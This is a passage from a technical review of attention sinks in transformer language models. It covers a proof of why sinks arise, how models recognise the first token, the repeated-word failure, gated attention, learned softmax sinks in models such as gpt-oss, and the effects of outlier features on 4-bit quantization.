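The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that in an accurate model, some ordinary position puts a noticeable share of its attention on an ordinary token. The output at that position has to be zero, so the token's value vector must be close to zero. But at the trigger, the model has to output the average content of these same tokens, which it can't do if their value vectors are close to zero. Only the start token's value vector can be zero without causing errors, because the start token has no content to contribute to the average.

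Ran-Milo also constructed a ReLU attention layer that solves the task perfectly and gives the start token no attention. The theorem extends to other kinds of attention if the weights always sum to at least a fixed positive amount and adding a token never increases the weights of the others. Softmax-1 doesn't meet the first condition, since its weights can all approach zero.

The implications for language models are less certain. The theorem assumes attention layers without feed-forward blocks, normalization or residual addition, and inputs that explicitly label the start token and the trigger. It also requires a small worst-case error, while a language model minimizes its average error and can correct an unwanted output in a later block. For models with several layers, the theorem guarantees only that some layer has a sink at some position. In Ran-Milo's experiments, which did include residual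 addition, a four-layer model with four heads per layer solved the task with one head that had no sink. The theorem doesn't concern massive activations, so it can't show that a model needs extreme values to build its sink.

### How a model recognizes the first token

Attention heads can use a token as a sink only if something distinguishes it from the other tokens. Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026) argue in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* that the causal mask matters more for this than the position encoding, because the mask leaves the first token with only itself to attend to. RoPE is the rotation of queries and keys that Llama and many other models use to encode position.

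They ran two interventions on five trained models, using texts without a start marker. In one, they gave the first token's key the rotation of a random later position. In the other, they forced token 16 to attend only to itself in every layer, as Siquan Li and colleagues had done with token 10 in LLaMA2-7B. The figures are sink ratios, calculated for the first token and for token 16:

| Model | First token | First token, other rotation | Token 16 | Token 16, attending only to itself |
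|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 93.1% | 92.7% | 0.7% | 84.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 92.2% | 91.3% | 0.1% | 74.2% |
| Qwen2-7B | 81.7% | 79.3% | 0.0% | 50.9% |
| Pythia-1B | 73.4% | 75.5% | 0.0% | 47.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 3.4% | 15.3% | 3.7% | 15.1% |

Kiya and colleagues found that changing the RoPE rotation of the first token's key had little effect on the four models with a clear sink. They changed only that key, so the result doesn't rule out every influence of RoPE. Isolating token 16, however, created a new sink. Isolating it in only the first three layers produced at least 90 percent of the full effect, while isolating it in only middle or late layers had almost no effect. The early layers therefore identify the token, and later layers retain that information.

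*What Makes Position Zero Special?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) attributes the effect, as Siquan Li and colleagues do, to the first token's attention output, which is not an average of different value vectors. In the paper's measurements of the first layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the attention output had a length of 0.87 at the first token, 0.82 at the second and 0.59 at the 65th.

A start marker can also trigger a sink regardless of its position. When Kiya and colleagues moved LLaMA2-7B's marker to position 16, it was a sink in 76 percent of heads, but the ordinary word now in first place was still a sink in 92 percent. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) describes models in which a marker more fully replaces the first token as the main sink. An end-of-text marker inserted into a passage became the strongest sink in 88 to 95 percent of tests on the ordinary model.

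Mistral's attention sink depends almost entirely on the start-of-sequence marker. Peng and colleagues found a sink ratio of 87 percent with the marker and 2 percent without it. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the marker only lowered the ratio from 94 to 89 percent, and only the first two layers changed. They attribute Mistral's dependence to its sliding attention window, which prevents later tokens in long texts from attending to the first one. Mistral may also depend on the marker because it always came first during training. Small models that Barbero and colleagues trained this way became just as dependent on it.

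*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) makes a stronger claim for the mask, which is that it forces sinks to exist before any training. The paper considers a network that only averages. After H layers, a token at relative position x in the text, from 0 to 1, has an influence on the output of

(ln 1/x)^(H−1) / (H−1)!

compared with an average of 1. In a network with four layers, a token 1 percent of the way into the text has about 16 times the average influence. But influence accumulated over several layers is not the same as attention in one head. The formula assumes that every head spreads its attention evenly, which is the opposite of a sink, and Gu and colleagues saw no sinks until after step 1,000.

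Sinks also form without a causal mask. BERT's heads attended to separators, and sinks also appear in diffusion language models, which read in both directions and fill in masked words over several steps. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Language Models* (2025) finds that these sinks move during generation and often fall on punctuation. *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports earlier findings that blocking the main sinks in such models did only minor harm. The causal mask therefore seems to determine where sinks form in most language models, but not whether they form.

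### Why models fail to repeat a word

When asked to repeat one word many times, a language model often stops after a while and produces unrelated text. Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, traced this long-standing failure to the circuit that creates the attention sink.

In LLaMA2-7B, the heads of the first layer tend to attend to tokens other than the current one. The first token can attend only to itself, so its attention output differs from that of later tokens, and a single feed-forward unit can separate it from them perfectly. In the second layer, units 7890 and 10411 respond to this difference by adding very large values to the hidden state. Siquan Li and colleagues later identified unit 7890 as a source of the massive activation.

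This method of detection fails when one word is repeated many times. A copy that attends to another copy gets the same value vector as it would from attending to itself, so the output resembles that of the word alone. Only the text before the repetitions can make the output differ, and its share of the attention shrinks as the copies accumulate. If ten earlier tokens each have an attention score 3 higher than the copies, they receive about 17 percent of the attention after 1,000 copies and less than 5 percent after 4,000. Yona and colleagues proved that the last copy's hidden state converges to that of the word alone as the number of copies grows.

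Creating false sinks took about 450 repetitions in LLaMA1-7B, 1,000 in LLaMA2-7B, 1,200 in Mistral-7B and 4,000 in LLaMA3-8B. Setting the responsible units to zero shrank the hidden states of both the start marker and the repeated words, which shows that the same units enlarge both.

Yona and colleagues then repaired the model without removing its real sink. At every position after the first, they replaced the activation of unit 7890 with its value at the second token, where it is normally small. In their examples, the repaired model kept repeating the word. On five benchmarks, none of LLaMA2-7B's scores fell by more than 0.2 points, while Mistral's fell by 0.5 to 1.1 points.

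The repair is good evidence that false sinks cause the failure, because it changes only one unit and leaves the real sink in place. It is not an independent test of the sink mechanism, since Yona and colleagues identified the responsible units partly by their effect on repeated words. The explanation is also incomplete, because some words, such as "dust", didn't create false sinks in LLaMA2-7B however often they were repeated. The paper gives no success rate for the repair, and the exact behavior of the first layer was specific to LLaMA2. The experiment tests how a model identifies its sink, but it doesn't show what the real sink is for.

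### Where the accounts make different predictions

Explanations for attention sinks overlap considerably. A head that adds nothing to the hidden state also mixes in no information from other tokens, so a no-op in one head limits mixing in the whole network. Barbero and colleagues themselves describe the apostrophe head in Gemma 7B as performing an approximate no-op. The key bias described by Gu and colleagues is one way to implement a no-op, and the feedback loop described by Guo and colleagues is one way training can produce it.

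Guo and colleagues and Ran-Milo both found strong attention sinks in one-layer models, where the need for attention heads to be inactive on some inputs was enough to produce them. This suggests that the main purpose of sinks isn't to prevent over-mixing, the repeated averaging of token representations across layers, since a one-layer model should have little need for that. Over-mixing may still be why deep models have so many sinks.

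The test with fixed value vectors also distinguishes between two possible functions of a sink, preventing mixing between tokens and keeping a head's output small. A constant value vector carries no information from one token to another, so a sink with a long constant vector would prevent mixing as well as one with a vector near zero. In the models of Gu and colleagues, heads stopped using such a sink as the vector grew longer, which suggests that sinks serve to keep the output small and not only to prevent mixing. These models had 60 million parameters and ten layers, and mixing may be less of a problem in them than in a model with 126 layers.

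The active-dormant account predicts that different heads are idle on different kinds of text, as with the head that responds to code. The over-mixing account mainly concerns the total attention that goes to sinks. Gu and colleagues found that this total is nearly constant across kinds of text, which fits both accounts if some heads become idle as others become active. Comparing the ratios head by head would show whether this happens.

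Some researchers have proposed instead that the model uses sinks to store information for later. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) notes that this and the no-op account predict the same measurable signature. But a sink at the first token almost certainly isn't used for storage, because the causal mask prevents that token from receiving any information from the text after it. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (2026) also concludes that sinks stabilize attention without holding content. Sinks later in a text could still store information, as could the registers of image models, which can attend to every patch.

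Researchers also have not settled how much a softmax model loses without a sink at the first token. Peng and colleagues found that helping a model form this sink earlier in training improved its later performance. But when they removed Mistral's start marker, which eliminated nearly all of the first-token sink, the loss on texts of up to 64 tokens fell slightly, from 2.44 to 2.39. Mistral can also develop massive activations at punctuation and common words, so its heads may have used those tokens as sinks instead. Measuring the sink ratio at every position and repeating the test on much longer texts would show whether Mistral can perform well without any sink.

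## Gates and learned sinks built into the architecture

If attention heads use sinks because the softmax gives them no other way to stay inactive, a model with a built-in way to turn heads off shouldn't need sinks. Ran-Milo's proof is compatible with this prediction because it applies to ordinary softmax attention, not to attention whose output a gate can shrink to zero. Since 2025, developers have built two such mechanisms into large models, mostly to improve predictions or to handle long texts with less computation. They are gated attention and the learned sink, an extra term in the softmax denominator. These models allow the explanation to be tested at a much larger scale than in the experiments of 2023.

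### Gated attention at 15 billion parameters

In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared more than 30 variants of attention for Alibaba's Qwen models. Their larger model had 15 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only a few of its many alternative feed-forward blocks for each token. The smaller models had 1.7 billion parameters and ordinary feed-forward blocks.

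The gate worked best between the averaging of the value vectors and the matrix that maps the result back to the hidden state:

output = sigmoid(Wx) ⊙ (a₁v₁ + … + aₙvₙ)

Here x is the normalized hidden state of the token that the head is updating, W is a learned matrix, and ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. A head can have one gate for its whole output or a separate gate for each coordinate.

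This gate is in the same position as Bondarenko and colleagues' 2023 gate, but it always takes the whole hidden state as input and can have a separate value for each coordinate. Qiu and colleagues mainly wanted better predictions and more stable training, not easier quantization.

These are results for the 15-billion-parameter model after 400 billion tokens. The largest activation is an average over layers.

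| Gate | Average gate value | Attention to first token | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.026 |
| One per coordinate in each head | 0.116 | 4.8% | 94 | 5.761 |
| One per head | 0.172 | 7.3% | 98 | 5.792 |
| One per coordinate, shared by all heads | 0.271 | 30.1% | 286 | 5.801 |
| On the value vectors | 0.221 | 29.7% | 125 | 5.820 |
| Learned but the same for every input | 0.335 | 36.4% | 471 | 5.917 |
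| Restricted to between 0.5 and 1 | 0.653 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.900 |

The first-token sink nearly disappeared when each head had its own gate that depended on the current token and could close almost completely. When any of these three properties was missing, the first token kept at least 29 percent of the attention. The no-op account predicts this, since different heads need to be inactive at different tokens.

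A gate on the value vectors reduced the largest activation to 125 but left much of the attention sink in place. The gate depends on the token that supplies the information, so it can't switch a head off for one later token and leave it on for another. But it can shrink the first token's value vector directly, which may be why the model no longer needed a massive activation for that.

The improvement in perplexity comes only partly from removing sinks. Without a gate, the value and output matrices amount to a single matrix of limited rank. A gate between them makes the mapping nonlinear, so the head can compute more. The gate restricted to values above 0.5 gave almost half of the best gate's improvement while barely affecting the sink. Normalizing each head's output, without a gate, also lowered perplexity, to 5.847.

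Extra parameters don't explain the improvement either. One gate per head added only 1.6 million parameters, yet it lowered perplexity more than 400 million parameters of extra experts, which gave a perplexity of 5.964.

### Stability and longer texts

Gating also allowed higher learning rates. Qiu and colleagues trained 48-layer models with 1.7 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens, narrowing the feed-forward blocks of the gated models to keep the total size equal. At a learning rate of 0.0053, perplexity was 7.363 without gates and 7.101 with them. At 0.008, training failed without gates, while the gated model reached a perplexity of 7.078. In a longer run of 3.5 trillion tokens, the gates nearly eliminated sudden jumps in the loss, but improved the final perplexity only from 6.180 to 6.130.

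Qiu and colleagues suggest that smaller activations reduce rounding errors during training in bf16. Sandwich norm, which limits large values without adding an off switch, also restored stable training in a shorter run at a learning rate of 0.008. This result supports their suggestion, but they didn't test rounding error separately.

The long-context results depend on how the model gets its longer context. After further training on texts of 32,000 tokens, the two models scored almost the same at that length on RULER, a set of tests of information retrieval and reasoning in long texts. Qiu and colleagues then used YaRN, which rescales the position encoding, to extend the limit to 128,000 tokens:

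| Length of text | Ordinary model | Gated model |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 tokens, before YaRN | 79.50 | 79.77 |
| 32,000 tokens, after YaRN | 37.94 | 72.88 |
| 64,000 tokens, after YaRN | 37.51 | 66.60 |
| 128,000 tokens, after YaRN | 31.65 | 58.82 |

The gate thus made the model much more tolerant of a changed position encoding, but hardly improved its use of long texts it had been trained to handle. Qiu and colleagues propose that the ordinary model's sinks fail to adapt to the new encoding. Kiya and colleagues later found that changing the rotation of the first token's key had little effect on sinks in several trained models, so this explanation needs a direct test, which could start by measuring first-token attention before and after YaRN.

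### Gates with and without access to the input

Shangwen Sun and colleagues varied the information available to the gate more systematically in their 7-billion-parameter models:

| Gate | Sink ratio | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.0% | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| From the current hidden state, one per coordinate | 4.5% | 202 | 10.0 |
| From the current hidden state, one per head | 6.4% | 186 | 10.1 |
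| From the current hidden state, one shared by all heads | 31.2% | 316 | 10.2 |
| Fixed, one per head | 41.3% | 1,884 | 10.1 |
| From the token's position | 41.1% | 1,755 | 10.1 |
| From the token's original embedding | 31.1% | 1,966 | 10.0 |

The hidden state contains information from the surrounding text, while the original embedding identifies only the token itself. A head that matches nouns to their verbs, for example, may or may not apply to a word, depending on how the sentence uses it. Even a gate that depended on the word left about two thirds of the sinks in place.

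The reason becomes clearer if we write an ordinary attention sink as a gate, as *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) does. Suppose the first token's value vector is zero. Let s₁ be its score, a₁ its attention weight, and Z the sum of exp(sⱼ) over all the other tokens. Then

output = (1 − a₁) · (weighted average of the other tokens' values)

1 − a₁ = Z / (Z + exp(s₁)) = sigmoid( ln Z − s₁ )

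A sink that receives 98 percent of the attention works like a gate set to 0.02. The gate's value varies with the current token because the attention scores depend on that token's query. A gate computed from the hidden state can replace this function, but a fixed gate can't, because it weakens or strengthens a head by the same amount for every token.

The gating results also count against the idea that sinks exist mainly to supply a constant bias. A gate multiplies the output and adds no constant vector, so the sinks should have remained if the model required that constant. The fixed gate doesn't test this idea because it doesn't supply a constant either.

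At first, this seems to conflict with the small GPT-2 in which Mingjie Sun and colleagues eliminated massive activations by adding a learned key and value to each head. But that design contains an input-dependent gate too. If a′ is the attention weight on the extra key and v′ is the extra value, then

output = (1 − a′) · (ordinary attention output) + a′v′

The current token's query determines a′, so the head can use the extra key to suppress everything else. The unsuccessful variant, which had only a constant vector, could not do this. Both experiments are consistent with a need for an input-dependent switch, but they don't rule out that the constant also helps.

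Fixed gates still halved the largest activation while leaving most of the sinks, and it isn't clear why. Activation size and sinks also changed separately in smaller experiments. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* reports a pilot in which a gate reduced the average largest activation from 74.9 to 36.2. The pilot also tested attention residuals, which replace the running sum of block outputs with a weighted average. These lowered the largest activation from 97.9 to 38.9, but the share of attention on sinks rose from 18.3 to 20.2 percent. An average can't exceed its largest input, so the design guaranteed part of that reduction.

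Gating doesn't always eliminate massive activations. In the Pythia-410M experiment from *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, it weakened the sinks and cut the peak activation from 643.0 to 157.4, still above the 2024 threshold of 100.

### A learned sink in the softmax denominator

OpenAI chose the other design for gpt-oss, two open-weight models with about 117 billion and 21 billion parameters. Every head has a learned number b, which enters the softmax like the score of an extra token with no value vector:

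aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / ( exp(b) + exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ) )

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), adding exp(b) to the softmax denominator, where b is a learned bias for each head, allows a head to pay no attention to any token. Softmax-1 is the special case in which b is zero. A head with a learned b of 5 can reduce the total weight on 128 equally scored tokens to 1 percent with scores of about −4.4, while softmax-1 needs scores of about −9.4.

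In gate form, the total weight on real tokens is sigmoid(ln Z − b), where Z now includes every real token. An ordinary sink has s₁ in place of b, and s₁ changes with the query. Because b is the same for every query, a head with a learned sink can change its gate only through its scores for the real tokens.

A learned sink is especially useful in models with local attention windows. Layers in gpt-oss alternate between attending to the whole text and attending only to the last 128 tokens. Once the text exceeds 128 tokens, the first token falls outside the window, so heads in the windowed layers can't rely on it as a sink. Xiao and colleagues had found that ordinary models collapsed when they imposed this restriction after training.

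Xiaomi tested the benefit directly for MiMo-V2-Flash, a 309-billion-parameter model with 39 window layers and nine full-attention layers. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) compares versions of a 32-billion-parameter model, each trained on 250 billion tokens:

| Attention | MMLU, general knowledge | BBH, reasoning | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention in every layer | 57.3 | 54.7 | 9.5 |
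| Mostly 128-token windows, no learned sink | 54.9 | 52.4 | 8.9 |
| Mostly 128-token windows, with learned sink | 58.3 | 56.1 | 10.3 |

The learned sink more than recovered the performance lost by using windowed attention. Xiaomi treats this as an empirical finding and notes that the theory is unsettled. The team didn't add a learned sink to the model with full attention, so it is unclear how much of the benefit is specific to windows.

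StepFun, another Chinese developer, had the same problem with attention windows but chose gates. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes its 196-billion-parameter model, in which three of every four layers use a 512-token window. The report explains that a window may contain nothing useful, leaving the head with unused attention, and describes the gate as a sink that depends on the data.

To choose between the designs, StepFun trained 100-billion-parameter models with each. The gated model scored higher on all six benchmarks, averaging 64.4 compared with 62.5 for the one with a fixed sink token. This favors gates in practice, but it doesn't show that they are better at switching attention heads off, because the advantage may come partly from the nonlinearity that Qiu and colleagues identified. StepFun also had to deal with sudden growth in activations in some expert layers during training, so gating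 attention doesn't prevent every kind of extreme value.

Alibaba's Qwen3-Next also uses gates. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, by an overlapping team at Alibaba, reports that the model's hidden states peaked at only 38.5 and that its attention sinks were weaker than those of the other models examined.

### Do models with learned sinks still have massive activations?

Published measurements of gpt-oss disagree. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* reports that first-token sinks and massive activations are both absent. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found both in the 20-billion-parameter version, and Chen and colleagues recorded a peak activation of 43,008 in the same model.

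The disagreement about sinks may come partly from averaging. *Before Attention Sinks Form* (2026) points out that the window layers can't attend to the first token once it has left the window. The attention maps in *A Unified View* average over all layers, which would make a sink in the full-attention layers look weaker. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues measured each layer separately and found that sink strength rose and fell as the two kinds of layer alternated.

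Averaging over layers can't easily explain the missing massive activations, because a value of 43,008 in one of 24 layers would still add about 1,800 to the average at that token. Chen and colleagues searched 5,000 texts for a maximum, so the extreme values might occur only in certain texts. Running the same texts through the same version and recording the position of every peak should resolve the conflict. For now, the direct measurements make it hard to claim that a learned sink reliably prevents massive activations.

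Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues think the model still needs massive activations because its learned sink has no value vector and so can't supply a bias. But Qwen3-Next has no massive activations, even though its gates also lack a value vector. The missing key may matter more than the missing value, as with softmax-1.

### Outliers as a way to rescale other features

*A Unified View* reports that Qwen3-Next and gpt-oss both still have a few dimensions with large values at nearly every token. It calls these dimensions residual sinks, and they closely resemble the outlier features in *LLM.int8()*. Giving attention a built-in way to switch off evidently doesn't remove them. The paper argues that they have a different function, controlling how strongly normalization scales all the other features.

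The row used earlier, (0.2, −0.5, 0.7, 60), shows how this could work. If the outlier were 30 instead of 60, RMSNorm would make the other three outputs twice as large. The model can therefore turn the other features up or down by changing one value, then discard that value with a small learned gain. In one of the paper's models, dimension 304 had a large value at every token, and its gain was as low as 0.004. A gain of 0.004 would reduce the outlier's output in the example from 2.0 to 0.008.

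The paper also derives a limit on the size of the output. Suppose the outlier accounts for a share r of the vector's length, and its gain is at most ε times the largest gain, g. Then

RMS(output) ≤ g · √(1 − r² + ε²r²)

When ε is tiny, the limit is 0.87g for r = 0.5 and 0.14g for r = 0.99. This resembles an attention sink, whose large score shrinks the other tokens' weights while its small value vector adds little to the output.

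To test whether training needs this rescaling, the team trained 2-billion-parameter models on 120 billion tokens:

| Change to the model | Largest activation | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6,000 | 1.964 |
| Hidden state clipped at 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.970 |
| Hidden state clipped at 100 | Training failed | |
| Dynamic Tanh instead of RMSNorm, lower learning rate | 73 | 2.216 |
| Gated attention | 2,800 | 1.957 |
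| Gated attention, hidden state clipped at 10 | 10 | 1.960 |
| Gated attention and PreAffine | 640 | 1.954 |
| Gated attention and GatedNorm | 430 | 1.951 |

PreAffine multiplies each dimension by a learned number before RMSNorm, so the weights can create the outlier temporarily. GatedNorm puts a small gating network after RMSNorm and can scale the features directly. Both reduced the outliers without increasing the loss. This is what we would expect if the model needs the rescaling rather than the large values themselves.

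The evidence that outliers are essential is weaker than the paper's title suggests. With gated attention, clipping every value at 10 raised the loss by only 0.003. Clipping values in an ordinary model may also harm training whether or not the outliers are useful, because a clipped value normally passes back no gradient.

The Dynamic Tanh result conflicts with the findings of Shangwen Sun and colleagues and of Owen and colleagues, who saw little or no harm from replacing normalization with Dynamic Tanh. The learning rate may explain the difference. In *A Unified View*, the ordinary model used a rate of 0.0043, about 14 times the rate in the experiment by Shangwen Sun and colleagues, but the Dynamic Tanh model trained successfully only at 0.0005. The gap in loss therefore reflects both the removal of normalization and the lower learning rate. Rescaling by outliers may be important for fast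 training but not necessary for a good model.

The paper acknowledges that it doesn't explain why such rescaling helps, but it gives outlier features a possible function that the no-op account did not provide.

### Effects on 8-bit and 4-bit models

Smaller outliers clearly helped 8-bit rounding in the earlier research models, though some of those tests, including one by Kaul and colleagues, used a single scale for each tensor. *A Unified View* used finer scales and 8-bit floating point, and found such small changes in accuracy that it focused on 4 bits.

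The team trained 24-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens, then quantized both weights and activations to NVFP4. All three models had gated attention. The scores are averages over 11 benchmarks:

| Additional change | 16-bit score | 4-bit score | 4-bit score with SmoothQuant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.71 | 50.89 | 51.23 |
| PreAffine | 52.99 | 49.84 | 50.23 |
| GatedNorm | 54.79 | 53.43 | 53.56 |

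The model with GatedNorm scored highest at 4 bits, but most of its advantage was present at 16 bits. Before SmoothQuant was applied, it led the model with only gated attention by 2.54 points at 4 bits and by 2.08 at 16 bits. The comparison has no model without gated attention, so it doesn't measure how much those gates contribute to 4-bit accuracy.

PreAffine cut the largest activation in the hidden state from 1,960 to 988 but lost the most accuracy under 4-bit rounding. It moves the outliers to a different part of the computation, and the rounding affects the inputs to each matrix multiplication, not the hidden state itself. A smaller peak in the hidden state therefore does not reliably predict better 4-bit accuracy.

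Released models provide less direct evidence. OpenAI stores the expert weights of gpt-oss at 4.25 bits per parameter, which lets the larger model fit on one 80-gigabyte chip. But the model card doesn't link this format to the learned sinks.

Xiaomi trained MiMo-V2-Flash on 27 trillion tokens, largely in 8-bit floating point, but kept the attention output matrices and some other parts at higher precision. The training method follows the one used for DeepSeek-V3, a model that has attention sinks, massive activations and residual sinks. Evidently, a model with outliers can be trained in 8-bit if the scaling is suitable and a few parts stay at higher precision.
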